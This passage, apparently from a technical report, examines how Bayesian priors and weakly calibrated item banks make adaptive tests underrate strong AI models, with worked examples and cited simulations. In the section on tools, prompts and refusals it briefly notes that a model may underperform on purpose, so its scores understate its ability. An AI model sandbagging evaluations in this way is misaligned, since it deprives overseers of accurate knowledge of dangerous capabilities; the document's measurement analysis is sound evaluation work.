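SE = 1 / √(1/σ₀² + I)

with the information I evaluated at the estimated ability. After the five passes it is 0.70, which puts the true ability about two standard errors above the score.

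Most models of ability 3 will fail at least one of the first ten items. On the ten items of the perfect run, a model of this ability passes 8.2 on average, which gives a score of about 1.9. The shortfall is then 1.1, larger than the 0.86 in the table, because the first few items were too easy to reveal much about a strong model. After an early fail, the adaptive test would choose even easier items.

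Spagliardi and colleagues describe the prior's effect early in the test as "beneficial shrinkage". It is beneficial for a model near the average of the calibration models, because one lucky pass or unlucky fail moves the score less than it otherwise would. But it also slows the rise in score of a model that is far above average.

### Simulations with human tests in mind

Researchers on human testing had noticed this problem by 1984, when David Weiss and James McBride published *Bias and Information of Bayesian Adaptive Testing*. They simulated 3,100 test-takers in each of eight data sets. Scores were unbiased only when the prior was accurate for the individual test-taker. When everyone started from the same prior and answered the same number of items, the bias was severe, and its size depended on the items' discrimination. A better item pool would not have helped, because the simulated pool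 was ideal and always had an item of the difficulty the procedure needed.

Weiss and McBride tested Owen's procedure, which approximates the posterior with a normal distribution. The approximation adds its own errors, so their result reflects those errors as well as shrinkage. Van der Linden, in *Bayesian item-selection criteria for adaptive testing*, considers the approximation unnecessary now that computers can handle the true posterior.

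Bock and Mislevy also found this pull without using the approximation. They simulated 100 test sessions at each ability from −3 to 3, in steps of 0.2, and ended each session when the posterior standard deviation fell to a set threshold. Estimates of extreme abilities approached the true value "from the inside" and stopped short of it. With a threshold of 0.3 or lower, the bias was at most about 0.1 for the middle 95% of the population and became appreciable only for more extreme abilities.

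Few pupils in a school test are that extreme, but a frontier model on a scale set by older models may well be.

Wang and Vispoel (1998), in *Properties of Ability Estimation Methods in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compared maximum likelihood with three Bayesian methods: the posterior mean, the posterior mode and Owen's method. Maximum likelihood had the lowest bias, but it had larger random and total errors than the Bayesian methods and was less efficient. Among the Bayesian methods, the posterior mean did best and Owen's method did worst.

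Wang and Vispoel also tried sorting the simulated examinees into three broad ability groups before the test and giving each group a different starting point. This greatly reduced the bias of the Bayesian scores, which suggests that even a rough idea of a test-taker's ability can remove much of the error. The sorting made little difference to the maximum likelihood scores.

### Tests that stop at a set precision

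In a variable-length test, the usual stopping rule counts the prior as part of the evidence. The standard error it uses includes the prior's precision, 1/σ₀², which is the same whether the prior is right or wrong. The test therefore can't be relied on to make up for a wrong prior by asking more questions.

The bias formula shows what follows. Dividing its top and bottom by σ₀² turns it into

bias ≈ (μ₀ − θ) × (posterior variance / prior variance)

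A test that stops at a posterior standard deviation of 0.3 has a posterior variance of 0.09. Under a standard normal prior, the final score keeps about 9% of the gap between the prior mean and the model's true ability. For a model of ability 3, that is a bias of −0.27, however many items the test used. Stopping at 0.4 leaves 16% of the gap, a bias of −0.48.

A narrower prior strengthens this pull, because it supplies more of the required precision before the model has answered anything. Frans, Braeken and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Priors in Polytomous Computerized Adaptive Tests*, measured the effect by varying the location and width of the prior separately. They studied clinical questionnaires, where a doctor may already know something about the patient and could build that into the prior.

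They simulated 100 item banks of 30 items and 100 of 60 items. Each item had five answer categories, which makes it much more informative than a pass-or-fail item. For each bank, they simulated 900 people, 100 at each of nine trait levels from −1 to 3. They centred each person's prior on the true trait level or shifted it by one or two units in either direction, and gave it a variance of 1, 0.5 or 0.25. The test stopped when the standard error fell to 0.316, but some runs also required a minimum number of items.

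With a minimum of four items, the average absolute bias was:

| Error in the prior's mean | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance 0.5 | Prior variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 too low | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 too low | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 too high | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 2 too high | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The biases in the table follow the pattern the formula predicts. They roughly double when the prior's error doubles, and again each time its variance halves, and they are almost the same size whether the prior is too low or too high. The test stops only when total precision reaches 10 (1/0.316²), and a prior with variance 0.25 contributes 4 of that before the first question. The biases are about half of what the formula gives for a test that stops exactly at the required precision, probably because four such informative items usually took the test well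 past it.

Frans and colleagues expected tests that stop at a target precision to recover from a wrong prior, but concluded that they mostly do not. The effect depended on the item bank. If the prior pointed to a part of the scale with many informative items, the test reached its target quickly and stopped with a badly biased score. If it pointed to a part with few, the test became much longer. A tester might notice the extra length, but could miss the bias because a short test with a small standard error looks successful.

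The worst cell of the table is an extreme case, because the true value is four prior standard deviations from the prior mean (two units, with a prior variance of 0.25). In a second simulation, Frans and colleagues used more realistic priors, based on how well a clinician's first impression had matched patients' later results. Compared with the standard normal prior, these priors shortened the test for 68% of 5,000 simulated patients and lengthened it for 3%. They typically saved one item in five, with about the same bias. An informed prior can be useful, provided its width reflects how often the information is wrong.

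For AI models, this is a reason to avoid a narrow prior based on something such as a model's size or its predecessor's score, unless the tester knows how accurate such forecasts have been. The clinicians' impressions, by contrast, had a track record with the same kind of patient.

### Recovery from early mistakes

So far the answers have been typical of the model's ability. But if a strong model happens to fail one of its first items, its score is estimated from both a wrong prior and misleading evidence.

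Variations on the perfect run above show how much this can lower the score. The model scores 2.54 if it passes all ten items, 2.19 if it fails only the last, 1.67 if it fails only the first, and 0.95 if it fails only the first two.

The scoring equation does not depend on the order of the answers. An early fail still lowers the score more than a late one, because a model that fails the first item gets easier questions for the rest of the test, and passing those is weaker evidence of high ability.

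*I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) found that simulated adaptive tests for students considerably underestimated able students who made early mistakes, even in tests of 45 items. The scores of weak students who began with lucky guesses were much less biased. *Application of Appropriateness Measurement to a Problem in Adaptive Testing* (Candell, 1988) made the first one to five answers random in tests of 15, 20 and 25 items and also found significant underestimation.

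The response curve can explain why able students have their scores distorted more, but the shrinkage formula cannot, because it applies equally to strong and weak models. A curve with a guessing parameter allows for a weak test-taker who passes a hard item, but not for a strong one who slips on an easy item. As ability rises, the predicted chance of passing approaches 100%, so a fail looks like very strong evidence of low ability.

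An example in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021) isolates this effect because it uses a fixed ten-item test and maximum likelihood, with no prior. The difficulties run from −4 to 4, and the guessing parameter is 0.2. A person who passes the five easiest items and fails the rest scores −0.22. Passing the hardest item as well raises the score by only 0.14, since the pass was probably a guess. Failing the easiest item lowers it by 1.42.

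The four-parameter curve adds an upper limit γ on the chance of passing, so that even the ablest test-taker sometimes fails:

P = c + (γ − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With γ set to 0.95, failing the easiest item lowers the estimate for the person in the example by only 0.06. Rulison and Loken found that this curve, combined with a less informative prior, reduced the bias for able students who started poorly, because their estimates recovered faster.

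Jian and colleagues report that Green (2011) objected that very proficient test-takers rarely fail items of medium difficulty, so the apparent bias comes from selecting the unlucky cases. This objection holds for a test-taker who follows the curve. In the perfect-run example, a model of ability 3 fails the first item in about 5% of sessions and fails both of the first two in about one session in 650. Such cases add little to the error averaged over all sessions.

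There is also evidence that the opening items matter less than many test-takers believe. *Guess Again* (2011), from GMAC, the body that runs the GMAT, used data from a live testing programme to simulate runs of correct answers at different points in the exam. It treats the special importance of the first items as a myth, though the effects varied with the run's length and position, the exam section and the examinee's ability. Rulison and Loken also found that a lucky start does little harm, but a simulation of correct answers doesn't show what happens when a strong test-taker starts badly.

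Green's argument is weaker for AI models if they fail easy items for reasons other than ability. A tool may crash, the model may refuse the task or put its answer in the wrong format, and an automatic grader may mark a correct solution wrong. If such faults affected 5% of items, independently of difficulty, about 23% of sessions would have at least one among the first five answers. The actual rate will vary between tests, and a tester can estimate it by rerunning some of the easy items that a strong model failed.

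### Accepting bias to reduce random error

Testers accept shrinkage because it makes the score less sensitive to luck. The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the score and the true ability. It equals the squared bias plus the variance. A prior adds bias but reduces variance, and for most test-takers this lowers the mean squared error. Bock and Mislevy point out that if the prior matches the population, the posterior mean has the smallest mean squared error of any score, averaged over that population.

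The approximation used to derive the bias formula also gives the total error at each ability. The table shows the root mean squared error after ten well-matched items of discrimination 1, for priors centred on 0.

| True ability | Posterior mode, prior SD 1 | Posterior mode, prior SD 2 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
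| 3 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

(The maximum likelihood column flatters that method a little, because it leaves out the sessions in which the model passes or fails everything and gets no score.)

The standard normal prior is the best choice for a model of ability 0 or 1 and the worst for one of ability 2 or 3. In general, the posterior mode has a smaller mean squared error than maximum likelihood when

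(θ − μ₀)² < 2σ₀² + 1/I

With ten items and a standard normal prior, the posterior mode has a smaller typical error than maximum likelihood when the true ability is within about 1.55 of the prior mean. If the prior is right, 88% of models fall in that range. If the models' abilities are instead centred on 2 with the same spread, the typical error is 0.78 for the posterior mode and 0.63 for maximum likelihood, so the prior makes the scores worse on average.

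Bock and Mislevy note that a tester can remove most of the bias from shrinkage afterwards by dividing each score's distance from the mean by the test's reliability, which for a standard normal prior is one minus the posterior variance. After ten items the reliability is about 0.71, and dividing an average score of 2.14 by it gives 3.0. But the correction also magnifies the random error, and it raises the mean squared error over a population that the prior describes correctly.

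Bock and Mislevy thought testers didn't need to correct for this bias when choosing between job candidates, as long as they scored everyone with the same prior and to the same precision. The biases are then comparable, so the tester can still choose the candidate with the higher score. This doesn't help an evaluator who compares one model with a fixed level of ability, because the prior shifts the model's score but not the level.

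Mean squared error also penalises an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally. That suits a ranking of school pupils better than a safety test, where missing a dangerous ability may do far more harm than a false alarm.

Averaging repeated tests also reduces random error without removing the bias from the prior. Suppose a model has ability 3, and an evaluator gives it ten separate tests of ten well-matched items each, scores each test with a standard normal prior, and averages the ten scores. The random error largely cancels out, but the average is still about 0.86 too low. If the evaluator combines all 100 answers and applies the prior once, the bias falls to about 0.12.

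## Why priors about AI models go wrong, and how models get misranked

A tester can reduce how much the prior distorts a model's score by starting from a better guess of the model's ability. Testers can usually base this guess on some evidence, such as the score of the developer's previous model. But AI progress tends to invalidate the assumptions behind such guesses, and using different priors for different models can give the stronger of two models the lower score.

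### Ways to set the prior

The easiest choice is the software default, a standard normal prior, which treats the new model as one more draw from the group of calibration models.

A tester can instead centre the prior on the average score of recent models. This assumes that the next model will resemble them, and it carries over any error in their scores. Suppose those models had an average ability of 2, and the tester scored them with ten well-matched items of discrimination 1 under a standard normal prior. That prior pulls their average score down to about 1.43, so the new prior is centred about 0.57 too low even if the next models have the same average ability.

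The predecessor's score is a more specific guess. Using it means assuming that successive models in a family differ by little, or by a predictable amount. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses a prior of this kind. It extends the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to rate AI models by their benchmark results. The researchers assumed that each release would probably improve on the one before it, and by more after a longer gap, but they let the data override this assumption.

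The researchers needed the assumption because benchmark results filled only 6% of their table of test-takers and benchmarks. Without it, repeated runs of the analysis converged on conflicting answers. But nobody had run the newest models on a group of older question-answering benchmarks, so the estimates for those models on these benchmarks came from the prior rather than from measurement. The researchers therefore left these benchmarks out of their forecasts.

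A tester can also forecast ability from a model's size, family or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). This assumes that the relationship found in past models still holds and that the tester knows the inputs. According to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, data on training compute are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities mostly test recent closed models.

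For its own index, Epoch AI uses a prior that is flat from −50 to 50 on the raw scale and does not depend on release date, developer or compute. This works because the index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, which is enough data to outweigh the prior. In an adaptive test with a flat prior, the posterior would peak at the very top of the scale after the model passed its first item.

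A prior centered closer to a model's true ability does not always give a more accurate score, because the score also depends on the prior's width, which the tester must choose too. The table shows invented priors for a model of ability 3 and the model's average score under each prior after ten well-matched items of discrimination 1.

| Source of the prior | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Average score |
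|---|---|---|---|
| Software default | 0 | 1 | 2.14 |
| Average of recent models | 1.2 | 1 | 2.49 |
| Predecessor's score | 2 | 0.5 | 2.38 |
| Forecast from compute | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.63 |

The predecessor's score is a better guess than the average score of recent models, but it leads to a worse result because the tester trusts it too much.

### Empirical priors in human testing

In human testing, an empirical prior is one based on background data about the test-taker. Frans and colleagues studied one example, the clinicians' first impressions. Van der Linden (1999) showed how to use background data to set an adaptive test's starting ability estimate, which determines the first item. Matteucci and Veldkamp (2009), in *Computer adaptive testing with empirical prior information*, used such data for scoring as well.

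Their method is a regression:

θ = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + β_P X_P + ε

The X's are background variables, such as scores on other tests, and ε is a normally distributed error with variance σ². Each test-taker's prior has the predicted ability as its mean and σ² as its variance.

Matteucci and Veldkamp simulated tests from a bank of 200 items, with one background variable and an error variance of 0.3. They ran each condition 100 times. For test-takers of ability 3, the average errors were:

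| Items | Standard normal prior | Empirical prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.77 | +0.13 |
| 10 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| 15 | −0.05 | +0.11 |
| 20 | −0.02 | +0.18 |

With five items, the empirical prior helped greatly. By 20 items, the standard normal prior had the smaller bias at this ability and the smaller root mean squared error, 0.28 against 0.33.

A further set of five-item tests used the background variable only to choose the starting point. The bias at ability 3 was −0.60, so a better start removed less than a quarter of the original bias. Most of the improvement came from using the background variable in the score.

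These simulations make the empirical prior look better than it would in practice. Matteucci and Veldkamp generated the background variable from the true ability, so the prediction was right on average even for the most able test-takers. A real regression predicts values closer to the average for such people, because the background variables explain only part of the differences in ability. If they explain half of the variance on a standard normal scale, test-takers of ability 3 have an average predicted ability of 1.5. An empirical prior therefore also pulls extreme scores towards the middle, though less than the default does. The same would apply to a regression that predicts the ability of the strongest AI models.

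Matteucci and Veldkamp (2013), in *On the use of MCMC computerized adaptive testing with empirical prior information*, tried the method on data from 660 people who took a personnel-selection test. They simulated adaptive versions of a number-series test, using each person's result on an abstract-reasoning test to set the prior. The empirical prior reduced the number of items needed to reach the same test information for people of low or high ability, but made little difference for those in the middle of the scale.

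Matteucci and Veldkamp think that high-stakes exams could not use background data in the final score, because people would call that unfair. They suggest using the data during the test but leaving them out of the final estimate. This would also help in AI testing, where separate priors can give two models different scores for identical answers.

### A moving population

The average ability of school pupils changes little from year to year, but that of AI models rises quickly, and the rate of improvement can change too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and alternative analyses gave figures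 from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. In either case, a tester can't safely apply one developer's rate of progress to another's models.

A tester who centres each prior on the predecessor's score will lag behind steady progress. Let every model improve on the last by d, and let e be the amount by which the tester underrates each one. The prior mean is then d + e below the new model's ability, and the shrinkage formula gives

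e = (d + e) / (1 + σ₀² I), so e = d / (σ₀² I)

With ten well-matched items of discrimination 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the error settles at about 0.4 if each model gains 1 over its predecessor. If progress doubles while releases keep the same pace, each model gains 2 and the error settles at about 0.8. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, a tester who ignores progress ends up more than one generation behind. Adding the expected gain to the predecessor's score helps, because d is then only the unexpected part of the gain.

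Some dangerous skills have improved faster than their past trend. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index that mainly measures how well models exploit known software flaws. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

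Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (July 2026) adds OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to the models far above the earlier trend. It calls the jump an apparent break that makes it hard to predict when openly available models will catch up.

Even so, a jump of this size causes limited error if the prior is otherwise up to date. On a scale where the best models gain 1 a year, seven months of progress is about 0.58. A tester who had followed the trend would set the prior mean 0.58 too low. After ten well-matched items, the reported score would be about 0.17 too low with a prior standard deviation of 1, or 0.36 too low with one of 0.5. With the software's default prior, which ignores several years of progress, the score of a model of ability 3 would be about 0.86 too low.

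An earlier version's score can mislead even when the later version has the same name. Some of the first tests of Mythos Preview used an early internal checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before development was complete. The checkpoint's cyber abilities were close to those of GPT-5.5, but the April version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, was much stronger. A prior based on the checkpoint would therefore have been too low for the April version. According to Epoch AI, scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the April version with GPT-5.5 were also close to the maximum, which hid much of the difference.

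### Uneven skills

A good forecast of general ability can still be wrong about a particular skill. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, four skill scales predicted held-out benchmark scores far better than a single scale did. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below human experts on abstract puzzles.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

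The unevenness extends to closely related skills. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting software flaws. The evidence for a similar advance in finding flaws was much less clear, because companies had also sharply increased their spending on the search. A tester who used the jump in exploiting flaws to set the prior for finding them could start well above the model's true ability.

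Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material, can raise a model's ability in one subject while leaving the rest almost unchanged. Suppose general ability and biology ability, both on a standard normal scale, have a correlation of 0.8 across models. For a model of average general ability, the tester would forecast a biology ability of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. If fine-tuning has raised the model's biology ability to 2.5, and it correctly answers five of ten well-matched items of discrimination 1 on a biology test, its score is only about 1.1.

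The vaguer standard normal prior would give the same model a score of about 1.8. The forecast makes ordinary models' scores more accurate but makes the specialised model look weaker.

### Tools, prompts and refusals

A test measures a model together with its setup, including the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, so a prior based on results from one setup may not fit another. In a passage quoted in Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity*, the UK AI Security Institute says that its token cap and simple agent software artificially lower success rates. The same limits let the institute compare models on equal terms. Its results would make a suitable prior for another test under those limits, but that prior would be too low for a test with more tokens and better software.

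The number of attempts can matter just as much. Epoch AI's cyber index combines tests that allow one attempt per task with OpenAI tests that count a task as solved if the model succeeds within 12 or 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. On an item with discrimination 1, going from 10% to 81% is equivalent to a gain of 3.7 in ability. Epoch AI's index can allow for this by estimating a separate difficulty for each benchmark, but a tester who uses a pass rate from one test as a prior for another has no such correction.

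Refusals can also make a prior too low. If testers left the predecessor's safeguards on and counted refusals as failures, its score reflects both its ability and how often it refused. That score is too low a starting point for a successor tested with its safeguards off. A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case its answers and any later prior based on them understate its ability.

### Mixed populations

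The calculations so far assume that all models follow the same item curves and differ only in ability. But different items can be hard for different groups within a population. Sawatzky, Ratner and colleagues (2016), in *The Accuracy of Computerized Adaptive Testing in Heterogeneous Populations*, studied how this affects an adaptive test of pain.

When 1,660 people in British Columbia answered 36 questions, a statistical model with three hidden groups fitted their answers better than a model with a single set of item curves for everyone. For example, how often pain kept people from eating was a much better indicator of overall pain in one group than in the other two.

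Sawatzky and colleagues then simulated answers from the three-group model and scored them with an ordinary adaptive test that ignored the groups and asked at most ten questions. Half of the scores were wrong by at least 0.24 standard deviations, and a fifth by at least 0.40. An ordinary analysis of all 36 questions did slightly worse (the same two figures were 0.30 and 0.46), so adaptive item choice did not cause these errors. A separate prior for each group would probably not have helped much, because the groups' average pain levels differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

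An adaptive test with separate item curves for each group removed nearly all the error, and no score was off by more than 0.23. That test had two advantages that a real one would lack. It used the curves that had generated the answers, and the researchers already had each person's probability of belonging to each group. For a new test-taker, they would have to predict the group from other information.

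AI models could form similar groups if developers train them on different material or for different kinds of tasks. Two models with the same overall ability might then pass different items, and neither a better prior nor a longer test would correct their scores. This inference comes from patient data, but it gives testers a reason to check whether model families differ in more than average ability.

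### How a stronger model can rank lower

A test can misrank models even when every item curve is right. For example, two models might each take ten well-matched items of discrimination 1. Model A has an ability of 2 and comes from a well-known family, so the tester centres its prior on 2. Model B has an ability of 2.5 and comes from a new developer, so the tester uses the default mean of 0. Both priors have a standard deviation of 1.

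Model A scores 2 on average, because its prior mean is equal to its ability. Model B's prior is 2.5 too low, and after ten items the score keeps 1/3.5 of that gap:

2.5 − 2.5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.79

The tester ranks B below A by 0.21, although B is stronger by 0.5.

To see when this happens, write w for the weight of the answers in the score, which is σ₀²I / (1 + σ₀²I). The average difference between the two scores is

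w (θ_B − θ_A) + (1 − w) (μ_B − μ_A)

where μ_A and μ_B are the prior means. The order reverses when μ_A − μ_B is larger than σ₀²I times the true difference in ability. In the example, the prior means differ by 2, and the limit is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. With 16 items the two models would tie on average, and with more than 16 the order would be right. If both priors had a standard deviation of 2, ten items would be enough.

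The models can end up in the wrong order by chance under any prior. By the same approximation, B scores below A in about 29% of sessions if both models have the same prior, and in about 63% with the two separate priors.

Separate priors make scores more accurate overall if they are right for each group. For example, if models from new developers have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only about 0.6% of them reach 2.5, so mistakes like the one about B are rare. But a tester has few past models from which to learn about a new developer, and an evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities may be looking for those rare cases.

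Using the same prior for both models avoids the problem if their answers are equally informative, as Bock and Mislevy pointed out for job candidates. With a standard normal prior for both, A scores 1.43 and B scores 1.79 after ten items. The prior reduces the gap between the scores and their random error by the same proportion, so the chance of a wrong order is the same as without a prior. A common prior also preserves the order of the models' average scores when both answer the same fixed set of items, since the stronger model is more likely to pass each item.

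In an adaptive test, models may answer different items, and some may answer fewer than others. Suppose the evaluator's time runs out after B has answered only five well-matched items, while A has answered 20. Both have a standard normal prior:

| Model | True ability | Items | Weight of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| B | 2.5 | 5 | 0.56 | 1.39 |

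Model B ranks lower again, this time because its score stays closer to the prior mean. Stopping each test at the same posterior standard deviation prevents this, provided both tests reach that level before they run out of items or time.

Under a common prior, unequal information can reverse the order of two models' average scores only when both models are on the same side of the prior mean. If one is above the mean and the other below, shrinkage brings their scores closer together but never reverses their order. New frontier models will nearly all be above the mean of a prior based on old calibration models, so unequal information can reverse their order.

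## Item banks calibrated on weaker models

The calculations so far treated each item's difficulty and discrimination as known, but in practice testers estimate both from the answers of earlier models. If those models are much weaker than the one under test, the bank may have no items hard enough for it, or the difficulty estimates for the hardest items may be too low. Either problem can make a strong model look weaker than it is, and a better prior on ability does not fix either one.

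### How calibration fixes the scale

Calibration starts from a table of passes and fails, with a row for each calibration model and a column for each item. The tester has to estimate both the models' abilities and the item parameters from this table alone. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) hold the item curves fixed and find the ability that best fits each row, then hold the abilities fixed and find the curve that best fits each column, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

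Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used marginal maximum likelihood instead. This method assumes that the calibration models' abilities follow some distribution, usually a standard normal, and finds the item parameters that make the whole table most probable after averaging over that distribution. The item bank therefore depends on an assumption about the spread of ability before any new model takes the test.

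Neither method can determine the scale's zero and unit from the answers alone, so these have to come from the calibration models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, for example, Land and Bikel (2026) set both from the 114 models whose answers they used to find wrong answer keys.

Ability and difficulty values depend on the group of models used to calibrate the bank. Suppose a newer group has an average ability of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the old scale. If the tester recalibrates the bank on that group, a model's ability of 3 becomes 1, and an item's difficulty of 4.5 becomes 2. The same standard normal prior then describes a much stronger population.

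*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) contrasts its scales with item response theory, because abilities and difficulties estimated in the usual way depend on the group of test-takers. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise warn against treating their item parameters as fixed properties of the items.

### An item that no calibration model passes

When every calibration model fails an item, the results show that the item is hard for those models but not how hard it is, and maximum likelihood gives no finite difficulty. Under the two-parameter curve, the probability that every model fails is the product of their individual probabilities of failing. Raising the item's difficulty raises all of those probabilities, so the likelihood keeps growing and never reaches a peak.

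Difficulty estimates are nearly as uncertain for items that only one or two models pass. Suppose a tester has 29 calibration models, the number Spagliardi and colleagues had for WMDP (Bio), and knows their abilities, which are spread like a standard normal distribution. Suppose also that the item has discrimination 1.

| Calibration models that pass | Difficulty by maximum likelihood | Difficulty with a standard normal prior on b |
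|---|---|---|
| 2 of 29 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 of 29 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 0 of 29 | No finite value | 2.7 |

The last column uses a prior on the item's difficulty, which is separate from the prior on ability. It gives every item a finite value by pulling difficulties towards 0. The posterior for the difficulty peaks where

b = (passes the curve predicts) − (passes observed)

The unpassed item is assigned a difficulty of 2.7, where the curve predicts 2.7 passes among the 29 models although there were none. An item whose true difficulty is 5 is also assigned 2.7 if all 29 models fail it, which happens about 73% of the time, and an item of difficulty 10 almost always is. With 192 calibration models, the same prior would put both items at 4.3 if every model failed them. The recorded difficulty of an unpassed item therefore depends on the prior and the number of models, and hardly at all on the item itself.

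Spagliardi and colleagues used a standard normal prior on difficulty, which is the default in their software, along with a log-normal prior on discrimination. They discarded items only when choosing fixed subsets of a benchmark, and only if the variance of the answers across models was 0.01 or less. Their largest table had 82 models, and a single dissenting answer among 82 already gives a variance of 0.012, so this rule removes only items on which all the models agree. (On WMDP (Bio), where a wrong answer counts as safe, a question that no model can answer looks like one that every model passes. The prior then keeps its difficulty from falling to minus infinity.)

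Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started with 5,255 items and kept 5,067 after dropping, before fitting, those without valid scores and those on which every model had the same result. The 188 dropped items were not necessarily hard, because the rule also removes items that every model passed. The number of items kept also depends on the models included. In an analysis restricted to 134 models, only 5,055 items showed any variation.

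Land and Bikel found that every generative model gave the same answer to 1,685 of their 20,986 items. Every model got most of these right, and only 27 were items that every model got wrong. Question-and-answer benchmarks may therefore lose few hard items in this way, at least when the calibration models include recent frontier models, as theirs did. A test of dangerous capabilities could lose a larger share, since its most important tasks may be ones that no earlier model could do.

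An item that every model fails may have a wrong answer key, so Land and Bikel checked all 27 by hand. Their automatic method, which flags items on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written and validated by experts. On these six, weaker models seem to have guessed, while stronger models settled on the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel note that testers cannot distinguish this from a wrong key from the answers alone. Cleaning a bank automatically may therefore remove valid hard items along with the faulty ones.

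Land and Bikel also kept every estimated difficulty between −2 and 2 to stop extreme values from destabilising the fit. This limit suits a search for wrong answer keys, but in an adaptive test it would cause an item of difficulty 5 to be recorded as difficulty 2.

### Models above the hardest item

Suppose the tester drops the items that no calibration model passed, the hardest remaining item has difficulty 2, and the new model has ability 4. That item gives 42% of the Fisher information of a well-matched item if both items have discrimination 1, and 7% if both have discrimination 2. Easier items with the same discrimination give even less.

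Adaptive item selection cannot make up for this, because it cannot provide more information than the whole bank would. Suppose a bank contains 100 items of discrimination 2, with difficulties spaced evenly from −2 to 2, and a model of ability 4 answers all of them. Together, the items provide less information about the model's ability than one well-matched item would. The model answers all 100 correctly in about 80% of sessions.

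After a perfect record, only the prior keeps the score finite. The same 100 passes give these scores:

| Prior on ability | Score after 100 passes |
|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 3.0 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 3.7 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 4.0 |
| Mean 5, standard deviation 1 | 5.1 |

One of the priors happens to give the correct score of 4.0, but it would also give 4.0 to a model of ability 6 with the same record. The record still sets a lower limit on the new model's ability. A model of ability 2 would pass all 100 items in about one of every 37,000 sessions, so the tester can safely conclude that the new model is stronger than that. A model of ability 3 would pass them all in 19% of sessions, so the tester can't rule out an ability of 3.

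Items with lower discrimination help somewhat, because a strong model still fails a few of them. If all 100 items have discrimination 1, a model of ability 4 passes 97 on average, and its ability estimate is about 3.2 under a standard normal prior. The 100 items provide as much information about this model as roughly 12 well-matched items would.

Some software also limits the score directly. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, scored simulated test-takers by maximum likelihood but kept every estimate between −4 and 4, so no set of answers could produce a score above 4.

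Spagliardi and colleagues are more optimistic about tests on which most models score near the maximum. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of their 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. The ability estimates for those 67 models still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues take this as evidence that item response theory can separate models with almost identical raw scores.

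It can do so to some extent, because two models with the same number of fails may have failed different items. But a model with a safety score of 99.9% has failed only one prompt in 1,000, so very little data determines its exact place on the scale. The prior also acts strongly on such a model. With a standard normal prior, the scoring equation implies that a model with a score of 6.06 has a sum of passes, weighted by discrimination, that is 6.06 higher than the curves predict for that score. The models at the top may be in the right order, but the distances between them are much less certain.

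### Small calibration samples

Calibration samples for human tests often contain thousands of people, but Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 to 82 models per benchmark. They held ten models out of each calibration to check their results, so they estimated the curves of 1,273 WMDP (Bio) items from 19 models.

The models are not independent either. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, 36 came from Alibaba. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may pass and fail the same items. Land and Bikel excluded any pair whose answers correlated at 0.8 or more, and still considered the effective number of test-takers to be lower than 114.

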